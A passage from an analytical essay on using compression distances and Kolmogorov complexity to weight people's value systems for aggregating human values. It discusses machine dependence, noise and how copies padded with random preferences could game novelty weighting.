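For example, if x compressed to 60 KB, y to 80 KB and the joined file to 100 KB, the distance would be (100 − 60)/80 = 0.5. If the two shared nothing, the joined file would compress to 140 KB and the distance would be 1.

The NCD can't serve as a weight because it is symmetric in x and y. In this example, x adds 20 KB to y and y adds 40 KB to x, so y's novelty is twice x's.

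Cohen and Vitányi (2012), in *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications*, extend the distance from pairs to collections of any size, duplicates included. For a collection X, they calculate

[C(X) − min C(x)] / max C(X without x),

where the minimum and maximum run over the members x. If some smaller collection inside X scores higher, X takes the higher score. They call the result the diameter of X. Suppose a third file z compresses to 50 KB, x and z together to 95, y and z to 110, and all three to 130. The formula gives (130 − 50)/110 = 0.73. But x and z by themselves are (95 − 50)/60 = 0.75 apart, so the diameter is 0.75.

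This measure is the closest the literature on compression distances comes to novelty given all the others, but it yields one number for the whole collection, not one for each member. The members' weights can be computed from the quantities it uses. Leaving out x, y or z reduces the 130 KB to 110, 95 or 100, so the leave-one-out weights are 20, 35 and 30. Cohen and Vitányi's algebra also contains K(x | X without x), the novelty of x, but only its smallest value enters the diameter.

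The diameter of a population would not be very informative either. When Cohen and Vitányi applied the formula to ten classes of handwritten digits, every class scored between 0.968 and 0.995. Computing the diameter exactly also requires checking every subset, about 2ⁿ for n members, though they offer an approximation that takes about n² compressions. Leave-one-out weights take only n + 1 compressions, one of the whole collection and one with each member missing.

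### One declaration in fifty languages

The best-known experiments with this kind of measurement used a moral document, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Language Trees and Zipping*, Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto (2002) compared versions of it in more than fifty languages of Europe and Asia. To compare Italian with English, they appended a short Italian passage to a long English text, zipped the result, and recorded how much the zipped file grew. They then repeated this with a long Italian text in place of the English one. Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier occurrences, and an English text contains few of the strings common in Italian. The file therefore grows more after the English text, and the difference is the extra length needed to code Italian with English patterns.

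Benedetto's group fed the distances for all pairs of languages into software that biologists use to draw evolutionary trees. The tree recovered essentially all the main groups, including the Romance, Celtic, Germanic, Slavic and Baltic languages, and left Basque on its own. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 52 languages with distances based on the theory above, again using gzip, and also recovered the main groups. Their tree put English and Maltese among the Romance languages, which they attribute to the declaration's Latinate English and the many Italian loan words in Maltese. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures*, a later paper from Benedetto's group, says English moves toward the Romance languages because almost half its vocabulary came from French. A smaller test that Vitányi and colleagues describe, with 16 languages from Europe, Africa and the Americas, separated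 the three regions fairly well but placed Dendi and Somali too close to the American languages.

This is impressive for a program with no dictionary or grammar, but it fails as a measure of moral content. All the files state the same rights, so a measure of moral novelty should have found almost no distance between them. If the speakers of each language submitted the declaration as their value system, every group would get a weight for its vocabulary. Basque speakers would presumably get more than Portuguese speakers, because the Spanish file already contains many of the strings in the Portuguese one.

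Benedetto and colleagues concluded that their distance represents "the real semantic difference" between texts, at least in their examples. But the versions of the declaration they compared hardly differed in meaning. Wang (2009), in *Comment on "Language Trees and Zipping"*, objected that the method at most measures how similar the two texts are, and that any encoding already contains human knowledge about the thing it encodes.

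Translating everyone's statement into English first would help, but only partly. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005) grouped works by Russian authors, first in Russian and then in English translation. In English, the groups partly followed the translators. They explain that the NCD picks up whatever feature dominates the similarity between two files, which may not be the feature one had in mind. They thought such mismatches were rare in practice, since most of their results matched expectations. But they could check those results against known facts, such as which composer wrote which piece, and nobody has comparable facts about how distinct two value systems are.

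Goodman (2002), in *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping*, tested whether zipping could recognise subject matter within a single language by using it to sort messages from twenty internet discussion groups back into the right group. Zipping made three times as many errors as naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, and took 17 times as long. Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto reran the test with three compressors in *On J. Goodman's comment to Language Trees and Zipping*, and all three did as well as naive Bayes. This suggests that compressors can recognise topics, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish moral outlooks, because a defence of capital punishment and an attack on it use much the same words.

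### What file stands for a value system?

The declaration was an obvious file to compress, but a person's values don't come as a file. Someone has to choose a text to represent them, and that choice largely determines what the compressor measures. The examples in this part are illustrations and don't come from any published study.

Religious believers might submit their scriptures. A scripture contains genealogies, poetry and history along with its commandments, and all of it adds to the compressed size. Two believers who submit the same book would count as duplicates even if they vote for opposite parties. Differences in length also distort the distance. *Analysis and study on text representation to improve the accuracy of the Normalized Compression Distance* (2012) points out that a very long text and a very short one can have an NCD near 1 even if they are about the same subject. If a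 scripture compresses to 1,000 KB and a creed that quotes it word for word compresses to 2 KB, their NCD is (1,000 − 2)/1,000 = 0.998. Novelty handles this case better because the creed adds almost nothing to the scripture, but it still favours the longer document.

A questionnaire removes differences in language and length. With 200 questions and five possible answers to each, each person's file can contain at most 200 × log₂ 5 = 464 bits. But whoever writes the questions then decides how much each subject can count. If only two questions concern animals, someone whose whole moral life revolves around animals can get at most 4.6 bits for it. If fifty concern religious observance, small differences in observance can add up to 116 bits.

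Recorded choices, such as votes, purchases and donations, avoid the gap between what people say and what they do, but they also reflect people's circumstances. Someone who never eats meat because they can't afford it leaves the same receipts as a vegetarian. Two people with the same values but different incomes leave very different receipts. Much of the novelty in a file of such records would come from where the person lives and what the shops there sell.

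In theory, the cleanest file would be the person's utility function, the Uᵢ in Harsanyi's sum, with a number for every outcome. Nobody has written one down for a real person, and the numbers would have no natural scale, since doubling every utility and adding 7 leaves all the preferences the same. A short program can convert one list into the other, so K(x | y) is tiny, but gzip looks for repeated strings of digits, finds few, and compresses the lists as if they were nearly unrelated. Rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1 would still leave someone to choose the number of decimal places. With six decimals, most of the bits would describe differences too small for anyone to care about.

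Successful applications of compression usually strip out superficial features first. Vitányi and colleagues describe a plagiarism detector for student programs that converts the code to a standard set of tokens before comparing it, because students hide copying by renaming variables. For music, researchers removed the instruments, titles and composers from each file and kept little more than the notes. In both cases the researchers knew which features were superficial, but with values this is often in dispute. Suppose one person opposes theft because God forbids it and another because it causes suffering. Their positions are duplicates if we remove the reasons but quite distinct if we keep them, and the two people may disagree about a theft that harms nobody.

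*Context Steering* (2025) acknowledges that features from compression are often hard to align with the task, and proposes a way to amplify the information that distinguishes one class from another. Using it here would require first deciding which classes of value system matter, which is much of what novelty weighting was supposed to determine automatically.

### When compressors run out of memory

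Even if the right file exists, a compressor can account for a person's overlap with the rest of the population only if it can detect that overlap, and ordinary compressors detect repeats only within a limited stretch of text. Gzip looks for repeats within the last 32 KB. Bzip2 splits its input into blocks of at most 900 KB and compresses each separately.

The historian Chad Black (2011), in *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*, ran into this limit while comparing guides to Ecuadorian criminal records, decade by decade. As a check, he compared each file with itself, which should give a distance of 0. For the 231 KB file on the 1780s, gzip gave 0.975, slightly more than the distance it gave between the 1780s and 1790s files. Bzip2 gave 0.288, and lzma, which has a far larger memory, gave 0.002. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the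 Normalized Compression Distance*, had already shown that a file's distance from itself depends heavily on file size and window size.

The distance of a file from itself, (C(xx) − C(x))/C(x), is the novelty of a second copy as a fraction of the original. With gzip, a second copy of Black's file would get 97% as much weight as the first. Dr. Evil could defeat the scheme by making each of his trillion files longer than 32 KB.

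Short files have the same problem once they are joined together. If everyone submits a 10 KB statement, gzip can compare each one only with the three or so before it. Two people with identical values would be given less weight only if their statements were close together in the file. Bzip2 would compare statements in groups of about ninety. Removing one statement would also shift the boundaries of all the later groups, so the total size could change for reasons unrelated to the person removed.

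In *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, Borbely (2015) tested four compressors and found that in all of them the gap between C(xx) and C(x) grew much faster with file size than the theory allows. She then used each one to assign malicious Android apps, some as large as 15 MB, to one of four families. Accuracy was 59.7% with lzma and 29.8% with bzip2, the latter little better than guessing. When she restricted the reference examples to files under 200 KB, accuracy rose to 82.5% with lzma and 75.4% with bzip2, but stayed near 30% with zlib, which uses the same method as gzip.

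Distances can also exceed 1. Li and colleagues saw this with gzip and bzip2, though they say the excess is rarely above 0.1. It happens when two files take more space compressed together than compressed separately. If the 60 KB and 80 KB files from earlier compressed to 144 KB when joined, the distance would be (144 − 60)/80 = 1.05. The second file would have a novelty of 84 KB, which is more than its compressed size.

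Better engineering can fix much of this. Borbely cut pairs of files into chunks and placed the most similar chunks next to each other, which raised bzip2's result from 29.8% to 52.2%. For a population, one would group similar people together before compressing, but this requires some other way to tell who is similar. A compressor with more memory can also help. Li and colleagues report that three compressors all produced the correct family tree for twenty mammals, and they expect other general-purpose compressors to work too if their windows are large enough. More memory would not have helped with the declaration, because its translations already fit easily into gzip's window.

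### Language models as compressors

A compressor that could detect paraphrases might help. "Killing is wrong" and "nobody may take a life" share almost no strings of characters, so gzip can't use one to shorten the other. A language model might, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling* (2026) calls such models ideal candidates for data compression. A word to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p is 1/2 and ten bits if p is 1/1,024. Arithmetic coding produces a file whose length is almost exactly the total of these bits, and anyone with the same model can unpack it. If the first sentence makes the model assign higher probabilities to the words of the second, the second takes fewer bits. A multilingual model could in principle do the same with translations.

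In experiments so far, better compression has not always led to better classification. In *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) used a small language model, RWKV 169M, to compress news articles, discussion-group messages and encyclopedia entries. It reduced the news articles to 25% of their original size, compared with 79% for gzip, and did about as well on the other two. They then computed NCDs and assigned each text to the category of its nearest neighbours. The language model classified the news articles better than the ordinary compressors did, but it only matched them on the messages and did worse on the encyclopedia entries. Two other small models, GPT-2 and OPT, showed the same pattern on the news articles and encyclopedia entries.

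So a model can be excellent at compressing single texts but mediocre at finding what two texts share, and measuring novelty depends on the second ability. In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues suggest this is probably because two texts joined end to end look unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes it harder for the model to carry information from one to the other. All three of these models are tiny by current standards, and a much larger one may well be better at recognising the same moral claim in different words.

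A larger model also brings more of its own assumptions. The 25% figure leaves out the size of the model. At 16 bits for each of its 169 million parameters, RWKV takes up about 2.7 billion bits, far more than anyone's statement of values. K counts the whole program, so leaving out the model changes the quantity from K(x | others) to K(x | others, model). In effect, the "others" now include everyone whose writing is in the training data. A creed that many websites discuss at length would score low even if only one living person held it, because the model could already predict most of it, while an outlook that people have mostly passed on by word of mouth would score high.

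This would let web authors reduce other people's weights without belonging to the population, and prolific authors would reduce them most. The result would also change whenever a company retrained its model. These problems remain even if one thinks real novelty should mean novelty compared with everything people have written.

The language problem also arises here. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) tested Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B on eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Traditional compressors beat it by a considerable margin, and its performance relative to the best of them was on average more than three times worse in the other languages than in English. This doesn't directly contradict the RWKV results, which come from a different model and different texts. If a model like LLaMA-3.2-1B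 set the weights, people who wrote in other languages would seem more original than English speakers with the same views. Gzip instead makes a language seem novel when its vocabulary differs from that of the other languages in the collection.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting to Decompress*, call the speed of language-model compression "painfully low", and leave-one-out weights for a million people would require a million and one passes through everyone's statements. A much faster first step would be to give a model the declaration in English and count the bits it needs to encode each translation. Apart from small differences in meaning between the translations, those bits would show how much weight a group could get from its language alone.

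## How the choice of language or reference machine changes the result

Even a perfect compressor's output is a program in some language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The number of bits of novelty in a value system therefore depends on the reference machine, which determines the language. There seems to be no published study of how this choice would affect the weights of value systems, so the applications to people below are illustrations based on general results.

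### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Suppose U and V are both universal machines, which means that each can imitate any other computer if it has the right instructions. U can then run a program written for V if we first give it an interpreter, a program that reads V's language and carries out its commands. Let a be the length in bits of the shortest such interpreter, and let p be the shortest program with which V produces x from the other value systems. If we put the interpreter in front of p, U can do the same job, so

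K_U(x | others) ≤ K_V(x | others) + a.

The only other thing the proof requires is that U can detect where the interpreter ends and p begins. By the same argument, if b is the length of the shortest interpreter for U's language on V, V's figure is at most b bits above U's. Neither a nor b depends on x or on the other value systems. This result is the invariance theorem. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains that this theorem is why people commonly speak of "the" Kolmogorov complexity of a string without naming a machine.

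The theorem allows two machines to rank people in different orders. Moving from U to V can lower x's novelty by up to a bits and raise y's by up to b, so x is certain to stay ahead of y on V only if it leads by more than a + b bits on U. Suppose the interpreters take 600 and 900 bits, and U gives x a novelty of 2,000 bits and y a novelty of 1,000. The lead of 1,000 bits is less than 1,500, so V could give x 1,400 bits and y 1,900. If these bits were used as weights, x would go from twice y's weight to about three quarters of it.

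Small novelties are the least secure. On these figures, someone with 10 bits on U could have anything from 0 to 910 on V.

### A value system built into the machine

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example of how much the machine can matter. In it, s is the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to output s. A second machine needs only one bit, because it is built to output s when its program is the single bit 0. If a program begins with 1, the second machine ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It is therefore still universal, and it needs at most one more bit than the ordinary machine for any other string.

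Anyone could choose a reference machine with a particular value system built in. In the four-person example, D had 300 random bits that nobody else shared, and so a leave-one-out weight of 300. On a machine with D's value system built in, that weight drops to 1, while A's rises from 20 to at most 21. Under novelty weighting, building someone's values into the machine takes away nearly all their influence, because a program can then produce those values without any information from the person.

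A machine can also make a simple string complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a hypothetical machine designed to output a string of zeros much less often than any other string of the same length, which makes the string of zeros the most complex of them. To raise the weight of a value system x, a designer could make the machine reject every program that outputs x unless the program starts with a particular thousand-bit password. This adds about a thousand bits to x's novelty and hardly affects the novelty of other value systems.

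Under leave-one-out weighting, a small built-in string can remove the weight of many people. Suppose a million people each have 1,000 random bits of their own. A 1,000-bit checksum can record, for each position, whether the number of ones across all the strings is odd or even. Anyone who has the checksum and all but one of the strings can work out the missing string. On a machine with the checksum built in, each person therefore has a novelty of almost zero. If the machine's designer left Dr. Evil's string out of the checksum, Dr. Evil would keep his 1,000 bits of novelty and have almost all the weight.

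This trick barely changes Shapley weights. The checksum is useful only once the other 999,999 strings are known, so it affects a person's weight only in the counting orders that put them last, and it lowers that weight by a thousandth of a bit. More generally, Shapley weights add up to the joint description length of the population, and a built-in string of 1,000 bits can shorten that by no more than about 1,000 bits, however many people there are. However, the designer can still choose a string that takes all 1,000 bits from one person's weight.

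Most bias would be less deliberate than this. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. On a natural machine, an endless string of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by endless ones, and the reverse is true on a gruesome machine. Neth points out that the result depends on which operations a language has as primitives, or basic commands.

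Moral languages can differ in the same way. Suppose one language has a word for harming anybody and a separate word for compatriots. "Never harm anybody" is then shorter than "never harm a compatriot". A second language has one word for harming a compatriot, another for harming a foreigner, and none that covers both. In that language, the rule that protects only compatriots is shorter, because the impartial rule has to mention both kinds of harm. Neither vocabulary is bizarre, but the choice between them determines which rule is shorter.

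### Miller's argument with three moral questions

A more exact version of this problem comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. The obvious method is to count errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Miller argued in the 1970s that the count depends on vocabulary. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One theory gets only the heat wrong, and another gets all three wrong. Now call weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. A forecaster who uses the terms "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" can express the same theories, but the first theory now makes three errors and the second makes one.

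The same argument applies to value systems. Suppose the questions are whether it is wrong to kill animals for food (p), to test drugs on them (q), and to keep them in zoos (r). X answers yes to all three, Z answers no to all three, and Y answers no to p but yes to q and r. A second questionnaire keeps p but replaces q with "p if and only if q", which is true when p and q have the same answer, and replaces r with "p if and only if r". In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

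| Value system | p | q | r | p if and only if q | p if and only if r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first questionnaire, Z differs from X on three answers and from Y on two, for a total of five. X's total is four and Y's is three, so Z is the most distinct. On the second questionnaire, everyone holds the same views as before, but X and Z differ only on p. Y differs from X on all three answers and from Z on two, so Y is now the most distinct with a total of five, and Z's total drops to three.

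Either set of questions can be defined in terms of the other, so the second can't be dismissed as artificial on that ground. Someone who starts with the second questionnaire can define q as "p if and only if the answer to the second question is yes", and r in the same way from the third question. According to the encyclopedia, logic alone can't settle which set is basic. In the moral case, the second questionnaire isn't even odd, because X and Z both think that the three practices have the same moral status. Someone who cares about consistency might well regard Y as the outlier.

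The encyclopedia describes two replies that remain open. One is that some concepts match the real divisions in nature, and we should count errors using those concepts. For value systems, this would require knowing which moral questions are fundamental, and people with different value systems disagree about that. The other reply is that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions, because a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities lie next to it. Even if that is right, someone still has to choose one of the two questionnaires before calculating any weights.

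Description length works better than counting differing answers when there are many answers. Suppose X answers 3,000 questions at random, in a thousand groups of three like the one above. Y copies X but reverses the first answer in a hundred randomly chosen groups. W copies X but reverses the second answer in a hundred. On the first kind of questionnaire, both differ from X on a hundred answers. On the second kind, W still differs on a hundred, but Y differs on three hundred, because the answer to p affects all three questions in its group.

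A program that produces Y from X must specify which hundred of the thousand groups to change. This takes about 464 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them, and W takes the same. If the answers are from the other questionnaire, the program can convert them, make the changes and convert them back. The conversion rule is the same in both directions and doesn't get longer as the number of groups grows, so switching questionnaires changes each novelty by at most a fixed number of bits.

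With only three answers, this protection disappears. A program can spell out any set of three answers in three bits, and the conversion rule surely takes more than that, so no lead is big enough for the theorem to guarantee. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies the complexity of short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine a "fundamental problem" for them. Gzip would have trouble even with long files, because it can't detect the conversion rule.

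### The ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's suitcases

One way to try to avoid choosing between Miller's questionnaires is to ask every possible question. Three yes-or-no answers can be combined in eight ways. A yes-or-no question about those answers divides the eight combinations into those that get a yes and those that get a no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible questions. These include p, q, r and the two "if and only if" questions.

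On the complete questionnaire, everyone is equally distinct. X and Y both get a yes on 2⁶ = 64 questions, because each of the other six combinations can go in either the yes group or the no group. They both get a no on another 64, so they agree on 128 questions and disagree on the other 128. The same is true of X and Z, and of Y and Z. In general, if there are n objects and every set of objects counts as a property, any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

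The physicist Satosi Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the theorem and Goodman's grue as examples of the same dependence on logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both. For novelty weighting, the ugly duckling theorem means that a value system can stand out only if the measure ignores some questions or gives them less weight than others.

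Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman who tested whether zipping could sort internet messages) reached the same conclusion in an essay from the early 1970s, translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He considers several ways to define similarity by shared properties. If similar things must share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else. If they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. If similarity depends on how many properties they share, every pair gets the same score. That leaves counting only important properties, and Goodman argues that importance changes with context and interests. A bystander at an airport may compare suitcases by shape, size, colour or make, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about who owns them and where they are going.

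Goodman charged that similarity is a hopelessly vague idea. Psychologists have since made it precise with models in which the weights of the features vary with the context. But an aggregation procedure needs a single set of weights for everyone, and the choice of weights affects who counts as an outsider. For example, a committee that looked only at what people believe about God would find different outsiders from one that looked only at how they treat animals.

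Goodman also argues that similarity becomes superfluous once we specify the respect in which things are similar. To say that two suitcases are similar in being red is just to say that both are red. This argument doesn't fully apply to novelty weighting, because even with a list of important features, someone still has to calculate who is unusual in the population. But most of the moral disagreement would be over the list.

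Vitányi and colleagues call their compression method "feature-free" because it does not require a list of features, and say that it aims at a universal similarity measure rather than a particular one. They justify this by arguing that, apart from a constant, the information distance is never larger than any other distance in a broad class of computable ones, so it accounts for every resemblance that a program can exploit. They also say that anyone who already knows which features matter should use them directly, as when sorting cars by colour.

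Compression avoids the tie in the ugly duckling theorem because it ranks features. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, makes the ranking explicit by treating each property as a program that generates a set of objects and giving shorter programs more weight. An adjustable parameter, analogous to temperature in physics, controls how steeply the weight falls with length. When it falls very steeply, only the shortest programs matter and the work needed to add y to x becomes K(y | x). When it doesn't fall at all, every pair is equally similar again. The features that count as important under description length are therefore those with short programs on the chosen machine, and having a short program has no obvious connection with moral importance.

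### Are the constants small enough to ignore?

The usual defence is that built-in strings and passwords are tricks, and that sensible machines give nearly the same results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. This would rule out Müller's machine, whose interpreter has to contain the million coin tosses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) objects that this test "just pushes the choice" back to the reference machine everyone is supposed to agree on.

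Some evidence suggests that the constants can be small. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) uses a method that estimates a string's complexity from how often small Turing machines output it. It reports that the constant between the results for machines of different sizes was very small. However, these machines all belong to one family, and each size includes the smaller ones as special cases. A comparison of languages that different people designed for different purposes would be more useful.

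Some reference machines that people might actually use are extremely far apart. Using the language model RWKV as the reference machine, for example, builds in all 2.7 billion bits of its parameters. An interpreter for RWKV on a bare computer might need most of those bits, so the invariance theorem gives no useful limit on how much a person's measured novelty could change between the two. The theorem doesn't apply to gzip and lzma, because neither is a universal machine and no compressed file can make one behave like the other. It therefore sets no limit on how far their results can differ, as they did for the second copy of Black's file.

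Even if human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of language can still matter, because the weights depend on novelty, which can be a very small part of a value system's total description length. If a value system takes a million bits to describe, a 1,000-bit interpreter changes that length by only 0.1%. But if 99.9% of the value system can be reconstructed from other people's, its novelty is also 1,000 bits, as much as the interpreter. If interpreters in both directions take 1,000 bits, two people are guaranteed to keep the same order only if their novelty differs by more than 2,000 bits.

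Richness helps more if the procedure compares whole traditions rather than individuals. Buddhism might contain many thousands of bits that nobody could reconstruct from the other religions. Among individuals, the lead is safest for those with a great deal of content that nobody shares, like D but with several orders of magnitude more of it. The choice of machine could easily change the order of ordinary people, who differ from their neighbours in a few convictions.

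For some kinds of prediction, more data makes the choice of machine unimportant. Solomonoff prediction is an idealized method that expects data to continue in ways that short programs can produce. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when this method predicts a sequence generated by a program, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. The paper contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the same kind of prediction to choose its actions. AIXI has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences. Weighting value systems seems more like AIXI's situation, because the procedure acts on the weights and no later observation reveals that someone's novelty was underestimated by 500 bits.

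Neth identifies a further problem with relying on convergence. The ideal versions of Solomonoff prediction converge as data accumulate, but no computer can run them, and the approximations that computers can run don't always converge with each other. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the difficulty to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, one can compute a sequence in which each outcome that occurs is one to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. Novelty weighting involves a similar choice between an ideal that nobody can calculate and practical substitutes that may disagree however much people write about their values.

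### Averaging over machines

Even if no single machine is neutral, a suitable average over all machines might be. Müller tried to construct such an average, based on the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. For example, the machine with the built-in coin tosses starts behaving like the ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine can imitate it only after reading about a million bits.

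He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer. After reading each bit, the computer may treat all later input as a different computer would, so the bits produce a random walk from computer to computer. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer converged in the long run, that share would measure how natural the computer was and could serve as its weight in the average.

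Müller proved that the walk over all universal computers doesn't settle down. He constructed an endless series of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. Each machine Mᵢ turns into the next one unless the next i bits are all zeros. The chance of escaping is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never escaping is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

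About 29% of walks that begin at M₁ therefore go down the series forever, so no stable set of shares exists.

The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set resets to a particular universal computer whenever it reads a particular string. But someone has to choose the computer and the string. Müller also proved that no such set is uniquely natural. If a set works, relabeling its machines' outputs by a computable rule that swaps strings one for one produces another set that works equally well, in which the strings have swapped probabilities.

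Miller's change of questionnaire is a relabelling of this kind, because it matches each set of answers on p, q and r with exactly one set on the new questions. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose state one could record with either the positions or the velocities first. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity and must fail. He proves this for his own method and argues, without proof, that it holds for all others. The argument is convincing, since any measure defined on strings depends on which string stands for which value system.

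A more modest approach is to combine the results from a few dozen reasonable machines, but the outcome depends heavily on how they are combined. Müller's ordinary machine needs a million bits for s and the rigged one needs one bit, so with equal weights the average length is about 500,000 bits. Müller's formula instead averages the probability that each machine outputs s when it reads random bits. That probability is over 1/2 on the rigged machine and practically zero on the ordinary one, so the average is over 1/4, which converts to a description length of less than two bits. Even if only one machine in a thousand were rigged, the figure would be below eleven bits.

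The median is safer, because rigged machines can't move it far unless they make up nearly half the list. Comparing results across machines would also show whose weight is reliable. If one person had between 4,000 and 4,300 bits on every machine and another had between 20 and 900, the procedure could use the first figure and treat the second as unknown. This would detect quirks in individual machines, but not a bias that all the machines shared because the same sort of people had chosen them.

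### When every outlook has its own measure of simplicity

People who disagree about values may also disagree about which reference machine to use. Goertzel remarks in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* that different sets of goals and beliefs may come with "different metrics of simplicity". A theologian may find it simplest to derive all duties from God's will, while a utilitarian would find it simpler to start from pleasure and pain.

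If the procedure measured each person's novelty in that person's own language, people's convictions would come out short and their weights would be low, because people presumably have short expressions for what they care about most. Those who understood the scheme would submit a language in which their values took as long as possible to state.

Goertzel expects people to differ less about how to measure distance between value systems than about their goals and beliefs. As a compromise, he suggests looking for a single measure that is compact and similar, on average, to the ones people hold. This requires a default way to compare measures with each other, and he thinks carrying the process further would be overkill. It also requires an average over the population. If that average weights everyone equally, a trillion copies of Dr. Evil would choose the measure, and they could choose one under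 which small differences between them count as enormous.

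## Why noise and eccentricity score highly, and attempts to filter them out

Changing the reference machine can reorder value systems that contain some pattern, but it makes little difference to a string of coin tosses. Such a string has close to the greatest possible novelty on any machine that wasn't built specially to shorten it. A string of n bits can't have a novelty much above n, and nearly all strings come close to that limit. The chance that a random n-bit string has a program at least c bits shorter than n is less than 2⁻ᶜ (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). The same bound applies to novelty, because giving programs other people's value systems as input doesn't increase the number of short programs.

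On the questionnaire with 200 questions and five possible answers to each, someone who picks every answer at random scores about 464 bits, the maximum. If a second person has thought hard about the questions, and 150 of their answers follow from the other 50 by principles most people accept, their novelty is at most about 50 × log₂ 5 = 116 bits. The person who answered at random therefore gets at least four times as much weight. Every arbitrary yes-or-no preference adds one bit, whether it concerns torture or the colour of front doors.

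### PhilGoetz's objection as an argument

In the thread on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, PhilGoetz complained that insane people would get very heavy weight. He didn't give his reasoning in the comment, but one can reconstruct it as follows.

1. A person's weight grows with the information in their value system that nobody could reconstruct from the others.
2. Nobody can reconstruct patternless content from anything else, so all of it counts.
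3. Delusions and arbitrary preferences contain a lot of patternless content, while members of a homogeneous culture have little that their neighbours lack.
4. Having more patternless content is no reason for a person to have more say.

It follows that the rule gives some people more say for no reason, and that deluded people are among them.

The first two premises come from the definition and from counting programs. The claim about delusions is less certain. A man convinced that his neighbours are spies may derive hundreds of strange beliefs from that one idea. A short program could derive them too, so he might get less weight than a sane person with a few hundred unrelated whims. The argument is therefore stronger for arbitrary values than for delusional ones. The claim about homogeneous cultures also depends on the weighting rule, because Shapley weights give a large group most of the credit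 for the common core.

Someone might reject the last premise on the ground that people are entitled to their whims. If I want a purple door for no reason, that still counts in favour of my having one. But in Harsanyi's sum, the weight wᵢ multiplies the whole of Uᵢ, so bits that come from my opinions about doors also increase my influence over war and taxes. One could set a separate weight for each subject, so that novelty about doors counts only on questions about doors. But arbitrary views on serious subjects, such as a rule against starting wars on Tuesdays, would still add novelty on those subjects.

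### Padding a value system on purpose

Dr. Evil can exploit all this deliberately by giving each of a trillion copies k random bits of values that no other copy has. By my own illustrative calculation, which isn't from the thread, the copies together add about k × 10¹² bits. If the other eight billion people contribute a million bits each, their total is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, which he matches at k = 8,000. At k = 10,000 he has 10¹⁶ bits, or 56% of the combined total, and each copy needs only 1,250 characters of random preferences, about half a page.

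A million bits of novelty per person is probably too high. If 99.9% of that content overlaps with what other people believe, the rest of humanity has only 8 × 10¹² bits of novelty. Eighty random bits per copy would then give Dr. Evil ten times as much as everyone else put together. Those random bits would also make nearly all the copies different, so merging exact copies would not stop him.

If the procedure uses bits directly as weights, he can add all 10¹⁶ random bits to his own value system instead of making copies. Taking logarithms would stop this, because his weight would be only ln(1 + 10¹⁶), or about 37, compared with about 14 for a person with a million bits. But logarithms do little against copies, as with B's camp. A trillion copies with 10,000 random bits each would still have 99% of the weight.

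Storing 10¹⁶ random bits takes about sixty 20-terabyte hard drives, but a pseudorandom generator avoids that expense. This is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. (Cryptographers widely believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.) Like the digits of π, the output has a tiny ideal description length, but a practical compressor would barely shrink it, so the measured score would still be nearly 10¹⁶ bits.

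### Two-part codes

One way to filter out noise is to describe a value system in two parts, a model that captures its patterns and a residue that supplies whatever the model leaves open. The minimum description length principle chooses the model H that minimises

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H),

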